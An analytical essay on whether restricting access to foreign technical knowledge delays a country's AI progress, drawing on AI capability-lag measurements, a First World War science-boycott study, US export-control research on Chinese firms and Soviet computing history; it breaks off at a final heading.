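# Does information isolation slow a nation's AI? Evidence from Soviet computing, China's firewall and Russia

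## What information isolation is and how a technological lag is measured

Information isolation is a country's reduced access to foreign technical knowledge. A government can impose it on its own people by blocking websites or refusing permission to travel. Foreign governments and companies can also impose it by refusing to sell or share technology, or to admit visitors. The Soviet Union built its computer industry under both kinds of restriction. China filters foreign internet services through the Great Firewall, and Russia today faces restrictions from both its own government and abroad. Anyone forecasting a country's progress in artificial intelligence has to estimate how much later the country will reach a given level of capability because of such isolation.

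The answer depends on what counts as technical knowledge. In *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, Goodman (1979) defined technology as the know-how needed to design, build, maintain and use a product, not the product itself. By this definition, a shipment of computers transfers technology only to the extent that its recipients can learn from the machines.

### The channels

Technical knowledge crosses borders by several routes, or channels. The US National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) lists seventeen by which American technology could reach the Soviet bloc, eleven of them overt (licences, trade shows, academic exchanges, turnkey factories) and six covert (bribes, illegal purchases, foreign agents). The internet and AI have since added more. Grouped coarsely, the channels that matter for AI are these:

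- papers, including books, patents, manuals and other open literature
- people: students, visiting researchers, consultants, partners in joint ventures
- machines that local engineers can run, study and copy
- espionage
- online search, which leads engineers to foreign documentation and code
- published models, above all open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run
- access to foreign AI services, which also allows distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another

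One channel for information is a poor substitute for another because each carries some kinds of knowledge better than others. The National Academies panel sorted the information that interests foreign governments into scientific theory, news of who is making progress on what, information embodied in equipment, and practical know-how about experiments and procedures. Theory and news travel well in papers and conversation. Most know-how is never written down, and people acquire it by working for a long time beside those who already have it, which the panel compared to an apprenticeship. A country that admits foreign publications but restricts travel therefore loses much more know-how than other kinds of information.

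Goodman called this condition semi-isolation, in which some channels, such as journals, stay open while others, such as travel, are closed. Total isolation is better thought of as one end of a scale. Goodman described the "almost total isolation" of Soviet computing before the 1970s, but also found that Western literature had influenced Soviet software from early on. Even an open channel takes work to use. According to the National Academies panel, the Soviet state employed tens of thousands of people just to sift and route unclassified foreign material.

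It also matters who imposes the isolation, because a government can lift its own restrictions whenever it chooses but has to negotiate, smuggle or find another supplier to get around foreign ones. The Soviet Union faced both kinds. CoCom, the Western committee that coordinated embargoes on strategic exports to communist states, restricted Soviet access from abroad, but Goodman judged that Moscow's travel limits on its own citizens "effectively prevented technology transfers" that Western countries would have permitted.

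### Things that come with isolation

Isolated countries usually suffer from other things at the same time, and it is easy to blame isolation for all of them.

The effects of an embargo on machines or chips are the hardest to separate from those of information isolation. A country under a chip embargo loses compute, the processing power available to train and run AI models, even if its researchers read every foreign paper on the day of publication. The two overlap because engineers also learn from foreign machines by taking them apart, which they can't do if they can't get them. It is useful for forecasters to ask what would change if the country got the chips but not the information, or the reverse.

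When specialists emigrate, a country loses some of its own expertise. Its access to foreign knowledge may not change, but fewer people remain to use it.

Closing a market to foreign firms protects local companies from competitors, which may help them grow, but it also removes a source of knowledge, since foreign firms bring products, service staff and competition. Goodman described how the non-communist industrial states accommodated American dominance in computing by letting US firms take large shares of their markets. Several of these states built respectable industries whose strengths often reflected American technology or competition, though most of their firms still struggled against US corporations in their home markets. A study that finds local firms thriving behind a barrier may therefore capture the effect of protection but not the loss of knowledge.

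### The frontier and the rest of the economy

The frontier is the most capable technology of its kind anywhere at a given date. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge or technology from those who have it to those who don't. A country can do well at the frontier but badly at diffusion, or the reverse. Goodman judged that by 1979 only the United States, counting its companies' plants abroad, made more computer hardware than the Soviet Union, which was producing more machines than it could support in the field. Soviet technology was still backward by Western standards, but Goodman thought the bigger problem was getting ordinary enterprises to use computers well.

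*Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a study of Soviet technology policy and export controls, judges the long-run success of any transfer by whether the receiving country can absorb what it imports, spread it beyond one or two showcase sites and build on it. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) put the Soviet delay between first interest in a foreign technology and its operation in a factory at two to seven years. The agency also noted that importing probably saved time for the individual plant, but that a technology might spread through the economy sooner if Soviet engineers developed it themselves, because they seldom started work on their own version until the import had already run in a factory. Forecasts of a country's best AI model and of how widely its economy uses AI therefore need separate estimates of isolation's effect.

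### Lag, gap and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A lag is how long after the leader a country reaches a given level of capability. A gap is the difference in capability between leader and follower on one date. Converting one into the other requires a rate of progress, just as converting the ten metres between two runners into seconds requires their speed.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is a measurement of how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower covers the distance as fast as the leader did.

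A measured lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best publicly available closed model when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. (A closed model's developer keeps the parameters private and sells access.) By 3 December the same model was 93 days behind. Between releases a lag grows by one day every day, so a figure taken on release day makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

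Measuring a gap requires a scale of capability. A common one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models score close to 100%, so Epoch AI links 41 of them through the models that have taken more than one. The statistical model behind the index has one number for each AI model, its capability, and two for each benchmark. The benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise around that point:

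expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch then looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the observed scores at once. The units are arbitrary. Epoch chose them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

In theory, a 10-point rise on the ECI means the same anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, comparing the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The objection seems right, but it affects gaps in points more than lags in time, because dating a lag only requires judging which of two models is better, not by how much.

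### A worked example: open-weight and closed models

Open-weight models matter for isolation because they cross borders easily. A country that can download them and has the chips to run them can use AI that is roughly as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model, regardless of what its own laboratories can build.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distance for the period from 1 January to 28 May. On average the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 4 months and by 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. For the speed, there is a separate analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026. It shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). So:

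lag ≈ gap ÷ speed = 8 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.57 years, or about 7 months

The confidence interval converts to between 6 and 9 months, so uncertainty about the gap doesn't explain a figure of 4.

Most of the disagreement comes from Epoch's rule for when a model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open-weight model counted as level with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule tests whether the open model could plausibly have caught up, so a model can pass while probably still being behind. When Epoch instead required the open model's central score to be higher, the estimated lag rose from 4 months to 6.

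The remaining month is harder to explain, but uneven progress is one likely source. The trend line rises steadily by 14 points a year, while the actual record rises in jumps. On 23 April 2026, for example, the best open-weight model by the September scores was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 151.0. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. Closed models had passed Kimi's level on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from 150.3 to 153.1. The lag was therefore about 5 months by date, but dividing the 10.7-point gap by the trend gives 9 months. The estimates differ because the division assumes progress at the trend's pace, which would have added about 6 points over those five months. The actual record rose by more than 11, starting well under the trend line and finishing above it.

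When a follower's level falls between two frontier models, an analyst can date it by the model above, which tends to understate the lag, or by the model below, which tends to overstate it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to the leader's progress and another to the follower's, then compare the two, although this hides any real break in the trend.

A gap in points can also change because Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. The gap between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points in the data behind the May estimate and 10.7 in the September data, though neither model had changed. The calculation above therefore divides a gap from one edition of the index by a speed from another. The lag is less sensitive to these revisions, because Kimi K2.6 falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in both editions.

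Six or seven months looks like a reasonable central estimate of the lag in early 2026, and four months looks like a low one. The true figure may be higher. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't practise on, and that the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

Other published figures differ partly because they measure slightly different things. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a gap of five ECI points, but for a single day, 1 September 2026, rather than an average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cybersecurity skills at 6 to 7 months. The choice of index can matter even more. For example, scaling01 placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, but about five months behind on a preliminary ECI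 score.

The speed of the frontier also changes over time. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year, and at that pace a gap of 8 points would be a lag of 16 months. A gap in points should therefore always be reported with the speed used to convert it to months.

### What would have happened without isolation

A lag compares a country with the leader, so even a well-measured lag reflects differences in money, compute, customers, institutions and luck as well as any effect of isolation. To separate out that effect, we would have to compare the country with itself over the same years without the isolation. Nobody can observe that version of the country, which is called the counterfactual problem.

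Early computing shows how misleading it can be to compare a closed country only with the leader. In the early 1950s Britain was a strong second to the United States, and West Germany, France, Sweden and the Soviet Union had all built working machines. By the mid-1960s, according to Goodman, the American lead was overwhelming, even over the open countries, so isolation can't explain all of the years by which Soviet computers trailed American ones. Suppose a closed country is ten years behind the leader and a similar open country is four years behind. Isolation could then explain at most six of the ten years, minus any delay caused by an embargo or bad planning.

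Other sources of a lag are difficult to separate from information isolation because they tend to share a cause with it. The state that kept Soviet engineers from travelling also restricted the spread of foreign computer technology once it was inside the country. When both happen in the same place and decade, it is hard to tell statistically which produced the lag.

Difference-in-differences approximates the missing comparison. It compares how much a group affected by an event changed with how much a similar, unaffected group changed. Suppose a government blocks a foreign search engine, and inventors who relied on it go from 10 patents a year to 9, while inventors who never used it go from 8 to 11. A before-and-after comparison of the first group shows a loss of 1 patent a year. But the second group gained 3, and if the first group would also have gained 3 without the block, the block reduced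 its output by 4 patents a year.

The method depends on the assumption that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the event. Researchers can check whether they moved in parallel before the event, but not whether they would have continued to. If an embargo began in the same month and hit the first group harder, the estimate would include its effect. It would also include any advantage that the second group gained from the first group's trouble.

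When both groups live in the isolated country, comparing them misses any harm that falls on both equally, which is a further problem for national forecasts. If the block also reduced every inventor's output in the country by one patent a year, the method would still show a loss of 4 for the first group, when the true loss was 5.

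## What happens to research when foreign work is cut off

The best causal evidence that scientists need foreign research comes from the First World War. In 1914 the scientific world split between the Allies (including Britain, France and later the United States) and the Central Powers, led by Germany. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) used this break to estimate how much scientists' output falls when they lose access to foreign work. Using difference-in-differences, they compared scientists whose fields had relied on research from the enemy camp with those whose fields had relied on research from home.

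### How scientific exchange collapsed

Harvard's librarians stamped every journal issue on arrival, and the stamps show how slowly German work came in. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war. It took about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 in the early 1920s, and didn't return to near its prewar speed until 1927. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 during it. A German physics journal reached the University of Heidelberg with much less delay than it reached Harvard, so late publication alone doesn't explain Harvard's wait.

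International meetings nearly stopped too. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 but only seven between 1915 and 1918. When congresses resumed in 1919, the organisers excluded German scientists from every one, and in 1925 they still excluded them from about half.

After 1914, citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations of research from home. Citations of enemy papers from before the war held up, so scientists probably hadn't seen the newer work, rather than having read it and refused to cite it. The titles of papers from the two camps also became less alike. That isn't necessarily a loss, because an isolated field can develop its own strengths, as Soviet mathematics did. Iaria and colleagues therefore measured output directly as well.

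### What the cut-off scientists lost

The study follows 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. The economists used pre-war citations to work out how much each field in each country relied on top research from home, from friendly countries and from the enemy camp. They defined top research as the 1% of papers in each field that were cited most over the following century.

American biochemistry and biology show how the comparison works. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and 32% of American biochemists' citations of top research went to the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6%. Both groups lived in the same country through the same war, so if German research mattered, the biochemists should have fallen behind the biologists after 1914. In simplified form, the statistical model is:

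papers per year = β × (pre-war reliance on top enemy research) × (1 after 1914, 0 before) + scientist effect + year effect + controls

The scientist effect accounts for lasting differences in ability, and the year effect accounts for anything that affected every scientist equally, such as a general wartime slump. The coefficient β then measures the extra loss among scientists who had relied on work from the enemy camp.

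The estimate implies that American biochemists each published 0.15 fewer papers a year than if they had kept pace with the biologists, a fall of 33%. Italian physicists were among the most dependent on enemy research, and their output fell by 55% compared with a field that had cited only top research from home.

Paper counts say little about quality, so the study also looks at three other outcomes:

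- **Nobel-nominated work.** Before the war, a scientist in a field dependent on foreign research had about a 0.001 chance per year of publishing a paper that led to a nomination. The estimated fall is also 0.001, which wipes out the chance entirely. Such papers are rare, though, and the estimate rests on 234 nominees.
- **Novel words.** The economists counted words that had never appeared in an earlier paper title, such as "isotope" and "magnetron", as a sign of new concepts. The cut-off scientists introduced fewer of them.
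- **Later patents.** They then searched the text of 2.5 million US patents for those words, 15 to 30 years after each paper. The cut-off scientists' words turned up less often, so the damage reached technology long after the event.

The result doesn't seem to come from the war itself hurting the cut-off fields more. It held after controlling for deaths and for fighting on a country's soil, and after excluding chemists, many of whom had worked on weapons. Obituaries showed no sign that the cut-off scientists had died at a higher rate. Their fields had been gaining on the others before 1914, so the fall doesn't continue an earlier decline.

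One remaining weakness is that scientists who had relied on research from friendly foreign countries also seem to have lost output. Their estimated loss is about half that of scientists who had relied on the enemy camp, though it is too imprecise to rule out no loss at all. The difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant in the main analysis either (p = 0.136). Exchange between allies also shrank during the war, so we would expect some loss from isolation, but we would also expect it if the war disrupted internationally minded fields in some other way.

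The cut-off scientists had not fully recovered by 1930, even though German journals were arriving almost normally by 1927, so reopening a channel may not undo the damage quickly. Journals, conferences and personal contact all collapsed together, so the study can't be used to estimate how much a country would lose if only one of them closed.

### Why the best work mattered most

Iaria and colleagues repeated the analysis with wider definitions of top research. The effect shrank each time:

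| Definition of top research | Main estimate of β | With the strictest controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most-cited 1% | −1.73 | −1.67 |
| Most-cited 3% | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Most-cited 5% | −0.38 | −0.69 |

(The units are standard deviations of yearly output, for an imaginary field that cited nothing but top enemy research.)

In the main estimate, losing the top 1% of papers did about twice as much harm as losing the top 3%. The estimate, β, measures harm for a given amount of reliance, so including the less important papers in the top 3% dilutes it. About 43% of citations to the top 3% went to papers in the top 1%. If losing the other 57% had done no harm, β for the top 3% would be about 0.43 × −1.73, or −0.74, which is close to the actual −0.78. On this rough calculation, nearly all the damage came from losing the top 1%.

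The strictest controls, which compare only scientists in the same field, camp and year, reduce the ratio from about 2.2 to 1.5. By the same rough calculation, the next 2% of papers then matter about 40% as much as the top 1%. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The finding that better work matters more seems solid, but the factor of two seems unreliable.

The economists explain this by arguing that the frontier of knowledge is "narrow-edged", with only a few papers moving a field forward. A likely reason is that an ordinary foreign paper often has a near-equivalent at home, while a breakthrough usually has none, and a lot of later work depends on it.

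Scientists in 1915 could not have ordered only the top 1% of papers, because that ranking relies on a century of hindsight. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the same economists therefore argue that access to the frontier requires both journals and the ability to recognise which few of the many new papers matter. Scientists learn to do this largely through personal contact with leading researchers. If so, a semi-isolated country may have the best papers and still be slow to recognise their importance.

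### What a closed border would cost the leading country

No modern scientific power has been completely cut off from foreign research, so Esposito (2026) simulated this for the United States in *Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation*. The simulation starts from 360,419 papers that were funded by the US National Science Foundation and led to a patent. Esposito traced the shortest chain of citations from each paper, through later papers, to the patent. The typical chain has three citations and spans eight years. American scientists wrote 83% of the starting papers and American inventors produced 62% of the patents, but foreign scientists wrote 56% of the papers in between.

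Esposito simulated a closed border by randomly deleting citations between American and foreign work, in steps from 10% to 100%. The simulation then rerouted each broken chain along the shortest remaining path to any patent, or dropped the chain if there was none. Esposito measured innovation productivity as the number of chains ending in American patents divided by the number of American-written intermediate papers on those chains.

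Full closure cut this productivity by 50% overall, by 48% across 11 fields that Congress has designated as critical, and by more than 50% in artificial intelligence. A half-closed border cut it by only 9% overall, because most chains could be rerouted.

The 48% fall in productivity is better read as a near-doubling of the domestic research needed per invention than as a halving of innovation. The number of chains ending in American patents fell by only 20% in the critical fields and 16% overall. Most of the fall in productivity comes from how it is measured. American scientists now write 54.7% of the intermediate papers behind American patents, and with a closed border they would have to write all of them. That change alone would lower the measure by 45%, even if every chain survived at its present length.

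A simulation like this can show how much of a country's technology rests on foreign science, and in which fields, but not how people would respond to losing it. The real loss would be smaller than the simulated one if American scientists changed topics or the government paid for more research. But the simulation also understates the loss by keeping every American paper, including some that couldn't have been written without foreign work.

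The simulation also treats every citation alike. If Iaria and colleagues are right that a small number of papers matter most, the effect of a partial cutoff depends on which papers it blocks. The 9% figure would be too low if the cutoff blocked the best work and too high if it blocked only the rest. The figures don't transfer directly to other countries, because the United States has an unusually large body of domestic science to fall back on and most countries would have fewer alternatives to foreign work.

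### Losing collaborators and losing goods at once

More recent evidence comes from the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods and technology. It had 3 Chinese firms in 1997 and 345 in 2022. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), found 182 listed Chinese firms in a global patent database. It compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records.

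Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or 14.0% after weighting patents by how often later patents cited them. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Among firms still patenting, the estimates imply a drop of about 16% for those with previous American collaborators and no clear change for the others. The firms with American collaborators also had fewer American inventors on their later patents.

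Listing cuts off goods and services as well as knowledge, so lost knowledge may not explain all of this effect. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, the company lost Google's services for its phones and access to the newest chips from manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung. If the firms with American collaborators were also the ones that depended most on American components, the study partly measures the loss of parts.

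The study's results for unlisted firms fit a loss of collaboration better than a loss of goods. Chinese firms that were not on the list but worked in the same technologies could still buy American goods without the new licences. Those with earlier American collaborators patented roughly 9% less, while those without showed no clear change. American firms that had worked with Chinese inventors also patented less. Supply chains could explain some of the decline, since an unlisted firm may buy from a listed one.

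An earlier American rule, from 2007, restricted exports of certain products with both civilian and military uses, but did not list firms. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, compared Chinese firms that imported the restricted products with firms that imported products the government had considered restricting but left out. The affected firms raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patenting by 41.3%. Firms that can no longer buy a product have a reason to invent a substitute, and those that have kept their foreign collaborators are presumably better able to do so.

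Studies of the U.S. Entity List disagree about its effect on research, so they don't establish that losing goods stimulates research while losing people harms it. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports that listing significantly increased both patent applications and research spending. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, used data from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending. The samples differ, and companies on a stock exchange may find it easier to pay for a response. It is therefore unclear whether listing raises or lowers Chinese innovation on average. The contrast between firms with and without American collaborators seems more informative, though it comes from a single study. The studies of Google's withdrawal from China, discussed later,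 examine something closer to a pure loss of information.

### From papers and patents to AI systems

Access to the very best work matters most, and this is probably the finding that applies best to AI. For a forecaster, the share of foreign papers that reach a country matters less than whether its researchers get the few important results and recognise them quickly.

According to *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026), Chinese patents in 2025 were more likely to build on Chinese research than on research from any other country. The paper argues that restricting exports of scientific knowledge to China is therefore losing its effect. China's growing reliance on its own research is real and should make isolation less harmful. But if most of the harm comes from losing a very small share of papers, a country could get most of its science at home and still be vulnerable.

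Domestic strength seems to help. Cao and colleagues found that listing barely changed total patenting at the Chinese firms with the largest patent stocks in their industries, and they doubt that the sanctions will have a strong long-run effect. In the First World War study, by contrast, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half, partly because they had published more before the war. Relative to pre-war output, the less productive half lost more. The break after 1914 was also much more complete than anything Chinese firms have faced.

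The size of these effects doesn't carry over to AI forecasts, because the studies measure papers and patents, while the forecasts usually concern the best system a country can build. If isolation cut a country's AI research by a third, as it did for American biochemists, and the country could advance only through its own research, it would do eight months' worth of work each year and fall another four months behind. But a follower that can copy published results doesn't have to discover everything itself, and one well-funded laboratory can build a strong model while the rest of the country's research shrinks. So four months a year is closer to a worst case for lost information than to a forecast.

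Patent counts can also overstate progress. A firm that reinvents a component it used to import may file many patents without getting any closer to the frontier, so the rise after the 2007 rule doesn't mean that export controls improved Chinese technology. Measures based on the wording of papers can mislead as well. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) found that security-sensitive terms became rarer in the titles and abstracts of Chinese computer science papers from 2018 to 2025, while they became more common worldwide. Wagner reads this as researchers adapting how they take part in international science. If they are mainly changing their wording, a count of sensitive papers would show a withdrawal that hasn't happened.

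AI also differs in how much is kept secret. German biochemists published their best work, so the war cut American biochemists off from research they would otherwise have read. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods private, even from researchers in open countries. Isolation can delay a country only by withholding what it would otherwise have learned, and in AI that may not include some of the most valuable knowledge.

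## Soviet computers before 1967: foreign papers without foreign contact

Before 1967, Soviet engineers could read much of what the West published about computers, but they seldom met the people who built Western machines and had few foreign machines to study. Their record is therefore a fairly good test of what a country can learn from journals alone. Their first computers were close to the best in the world. Over the next fifteen years, Soviet computers fell well behind, although the engineers kept reading the foreign literature.

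### A strong start

Sergei Lebedev's team in Kiev began work on the MESM computer in 1948 and had it running in 1951. It was the first electronic digital computer in continental Europe to store its program in memory, as nearly all later computers do. Britain's EDSAC had started running in 1949 and the American SEAC and BINAC in 1950, so the Soviet Union was about two years behind. In 1953 it became the third country to put a computer into serial production, with the Strela. By then Soviet engineers had also built the much larger BESM-1, which Goodman compares with the first American supercomputer, the NORC; the BESM-1 was less powerful but came earlier.

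It is uncertain how much the first designers took from the West. According to one legend, which appears in ETHW's *75 Years of Information Technology in Russia*, the engineer Bashir Rameev had heard about ENIAC, the large American computer of 1946. Rameev and Isaac Brook applied in December 1948 to register the invention of an "automatic digital calculating machine". *Tracing the Origins of the First Soviet Computers, Beyond Legends* (Cignoni, Prokhorov and Magoun, 2023) examines whether similar stories about Western radio broadcasts and popular magazines are plausible. Goodman has firmer evidence of Soviet interest. The Soviets tried to buy ENIAC's documentation and then the whole machine, and by 1950 they had built a punched-card calculator that followed the design of the IBM 604.

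Some insiders at the time thought the position was much worse. In September 1950 Mikhail Lavrent'ev, who directed the Institute of Precise Mechanics and Computer Technology in Moscow, told the staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans and had to catch up within five (Gerovitch 2001, *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*). ENIAC was then only four years old, so Soviet electronic computers can't have been that far behind American ones. The figure makes more sense as a guess at how long catching up would normally take, or as a way to motivate the staff. The MESM was running a year after the speech.

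Journals were probably almost enough at this stage because small teams built each computer by hand for scientists and engineers. Nobody anywhere had much experience of making computers in quantity, so Soviet engineers were missing little know-how.

### How the lag grew

By 1961 Soviet engineers had developed almost two dozen models of digital computer, but factories had made only a few hundred machines. The most important model was the M-20, which went to the military and to high-priority industrial enterprises. Design work began in the mid-1950s and production probably in 1958 or 1959. The M-20 used vacuum tubes, which American manufacturers were about to abandon for transistors. Transistors made computers smaller, cheaper and more reliable. A transistorised version of the M-20, the M-220, did not appear until late 1964.

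Goodman estimates that factories built perhaps 3,000 of the two models over about 15 years, or about 200 a year. IBM built more than 14,000 computers in its transistorised 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, or at least 3,500 a year.

The Ural-10 series, which a factory in Penza produced from 1965, was the first Soviet attempt at a compatible family, in which a program written for a small model also runs on the larger ones. Goodman argues that its true counterpart was the older IBM 1400 series, whose success in 1960 and 1961 had probably prompted the Soviet project, rather than the System/360, the compatible family that IBM brought out at about the same time as the Urals. The Urals were hard to program and poorly suited to keeping records. Goodman doubts that the Soviet Union ever made more than 1,000 of them.

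The BESM-6 was the most impressive Soviet computer of the period. It shared many features with the British Atlas, and until 1973 its processor was at least ten times as powerful as that of any other Soviet computer in serial production. Goodman judges its processor about as fast as the American CDC 3600's, but the whole machine much less powerful than the CDC 6600 of 1963–64. The popular history *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* gives a smaller gap, with the fastest American machines running at a little over twice the speed of the BESM-6. It also dates the first BESM-6 to 1968, while Goodman has production starting in 1965. Slow memory and poor auxiliary equipment severely reduced what users could get out of the machine, so its processor speed overstates its usefulness. Very few were built. Goodman counts just over 150 by 1977, and *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2* about 350 over 20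 years.

Goodman's dates give the following lags:

| Technology | Western example | Soviet example | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stored-program computer | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Large transistorised computer | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | about 6 years |
| Computers at the level of the IBM 1400 series | IBM 1400, 1960–61 | Ural-10, 1965 | 4 to 5 years |
| Integrated circuits, small computer | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 (not itself small) | Nairi-3, 1968–69 | 3 to 4 years |
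| Integrated circuits, medium-sized computer | RCA Spectra 70/45, late 1965 | 1972–73 | about 7 years |

These figures are rough, and using an earlier but less important Soviet model for comparison could shorten some of them. They also understate the lag for ordinary users, who often waited years for a machine that existed in only a few copies.

### Papers got through

Goodman found that Western computing influenced Soviet work in the early 1950s mainly through the technical literature. Feigenbaum's *Soviet Cybernetics and Computer Sciences, 1960* is a good first-hand account of how well this route worked by the end of the decade. Feigenbaum, an American computer scientist, went to Moscow in June 1960 for an international congress on automatic control and then travelled to five other Soviet cities to meet researchers.

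The leading people in Moscow were well informed about American computing. Andrei Yershov, who led much of the Soviet work on programming, knew of IPL and LISP, two recent American programming languages. The mathematician A. A. Lyapunov had organised a volume of translated articles about the American STRETCH computer. Feigenbaum concluded that the United States was clearly ahead in designing and producing computers, but saw "no gap in fundamental ideas", except possibly in how to make reliable transistors.

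Some Soviet researchers were also reaching similar ideas on their own. In 1955 and 1956 E. I. Arin wrote a program that learned to solve simple algebraic equations by trying out rules and favouring those that had helped before. When Feigenbaum met Arin in Riga, he recognised in Arin's work many of the basic pieces of a theory of problem-solving that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon had developed in the United States. Feigenbaum thought that Arin and his students might have arrived at the whole theory independently with a powerful computer, but they had only a small one, the M-3. His view suggests that more computing time would have helped Arin more than additional foreign papers.

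Ideology made the foreign literature harder to use, at least in the early 1950s. According to Gerovitch, the state told scientists both to overtake Western science and to attack it as reactionary, so anyone who borrowed from it risked being accused of "kowtowing". Some people also suspected that the West published false information to mislead Soviet scientists, since nobody would advertise a really good idea in the open press. Computer specialists protected themselves by presenting the computer as a neutral tool for calculation. They avoided cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and societies, which Soviet propagandists were then attacking. This kept their work safe but largely confined it to mathematical physics.

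Goodman calls the idea that Stalin's government suppressed computing "something of a myth", but sees some truth in it for economics, where mathematical planning methods met serious opposition. The state wanted computers, but politics limited the uses people could safely propose for them. Attitudes reversed after Stalin's death, and by the late 1950s Soviet academics and newspapers were wildly enthusiastic about cybernetics.

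### Machines and people mostly didn't

The first Western computer to reach the Soviet Union was a British Elliott 802, in 1959, eight years after the MESM started running. Other Warsaw Pact countries bought several more models, and small amounts of Western hardware kept arriving through the 1960s, but not enough for most Soviet engineers to gain experience with a foreign machine.

Travel was the tighter restriction. Goodman thought that Soviet and East European specialists could have had more contact with Western colleagues, and blamed the limits Moscow placed on its own citizens. Some specialists did travel. *Russian Visit to U. S. Computers* (Zaitzeff and Astrahan, 1959) describes an exchange of visits in April and May 1959, and Lebedev had been to the United States, Britain and West Germany. But few people took part. The American delegation of 1959 had eight members, according to RAND,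 the research organisation that two of them came from. Visitors can pass on news and theory in a few weeks, but engineers pick up know-how through a kind of apprenticeship that takes far longer.

The Moscow congress that Feigenbaum attended shows how a government can let papers through while keeping people apart. Delegates presented nearly 300 papers, and the organisers had printed almost all of them weeks in advance. But it was hard for foreigners to meet the Soviet authors. The hosts put the foreigners in one enormous hotel and the Soviet delegates in several others, and wouldn't officially disclose which ones. The congress had no message system, and most Soviet delegates didn't wear their name tags. Lebedev's institute turned away even visitors with written invitations from Lebedev, and one persistent Englishman had to be removed from the gate by force.

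Feigenbaum suspected that the authorities had denied this access because they couldn't supervise several hundred scientists at once. Access was easier in Tbilisi and Riga, where a single telephone call was enough to arrange a meeting. But in Yerevan, an institute whose director had been on the 1959 delegation to the United States told Feigenbaum to stop calling.

Blachman (1961), in *The State of Digital Technology in Europe*, judged Poland the most advanced in computing of the Soviet Union's satellite states and noted that several Polish computer specialists had recently worked in the West. This is weak evidence that personal contact helps, because a strong computing community is also more likely to be invited abroad.

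### Knowledge that stayed in Moscow

Even when foreign knowledge reached the Soviet Union, it didn't necessarily spread much further. Goodman blames political restrictions that kept computer technology from circulating inside the country.

Feigenbaum's visit to the computing centre in Tbilisi, the capital of Soviet Georgia, suggests how large the differences within the Soviet Union could be. The centre had opened in 1958 and employed about 200 people, and its specialists had trained in Moscow for two to three years. Yet they didn't seem to know of the American computer journals that colleagues in Moscow were reading. They were impressed when Feigenbaum described the computer that ran an American chess program as an old machine, and they plainly didn't believe the memory sizes he gave for ordinary commercial computers. This was one visitor's impression of one centre, but the gap between Tbilisi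 and Moscow would be hard to explain if the only barrier had been at the Soviet border.

Researchers could also be cut off from colleagues in their own city. In Tbilisi, two teams a few blocks apart worked on machine translation with minimal collaboration. In Kiev, the director of the computing centre knew little about the work of an institute set up to study the brain. Secrecy was partly a habit. When Feigenbaum asked the head of one Moscow laboratory how many people worked there, the head said "Enough," and then "Large" when asked for an order of magnitude.

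A country's best-informed researchers may therefore be a poor guide to how isolated its other specialists are. A forecaster who had interviewed only Yershov and Lyapunov would have concluded that Soviet computing was hardly isolated.

### What journals couldn't supply

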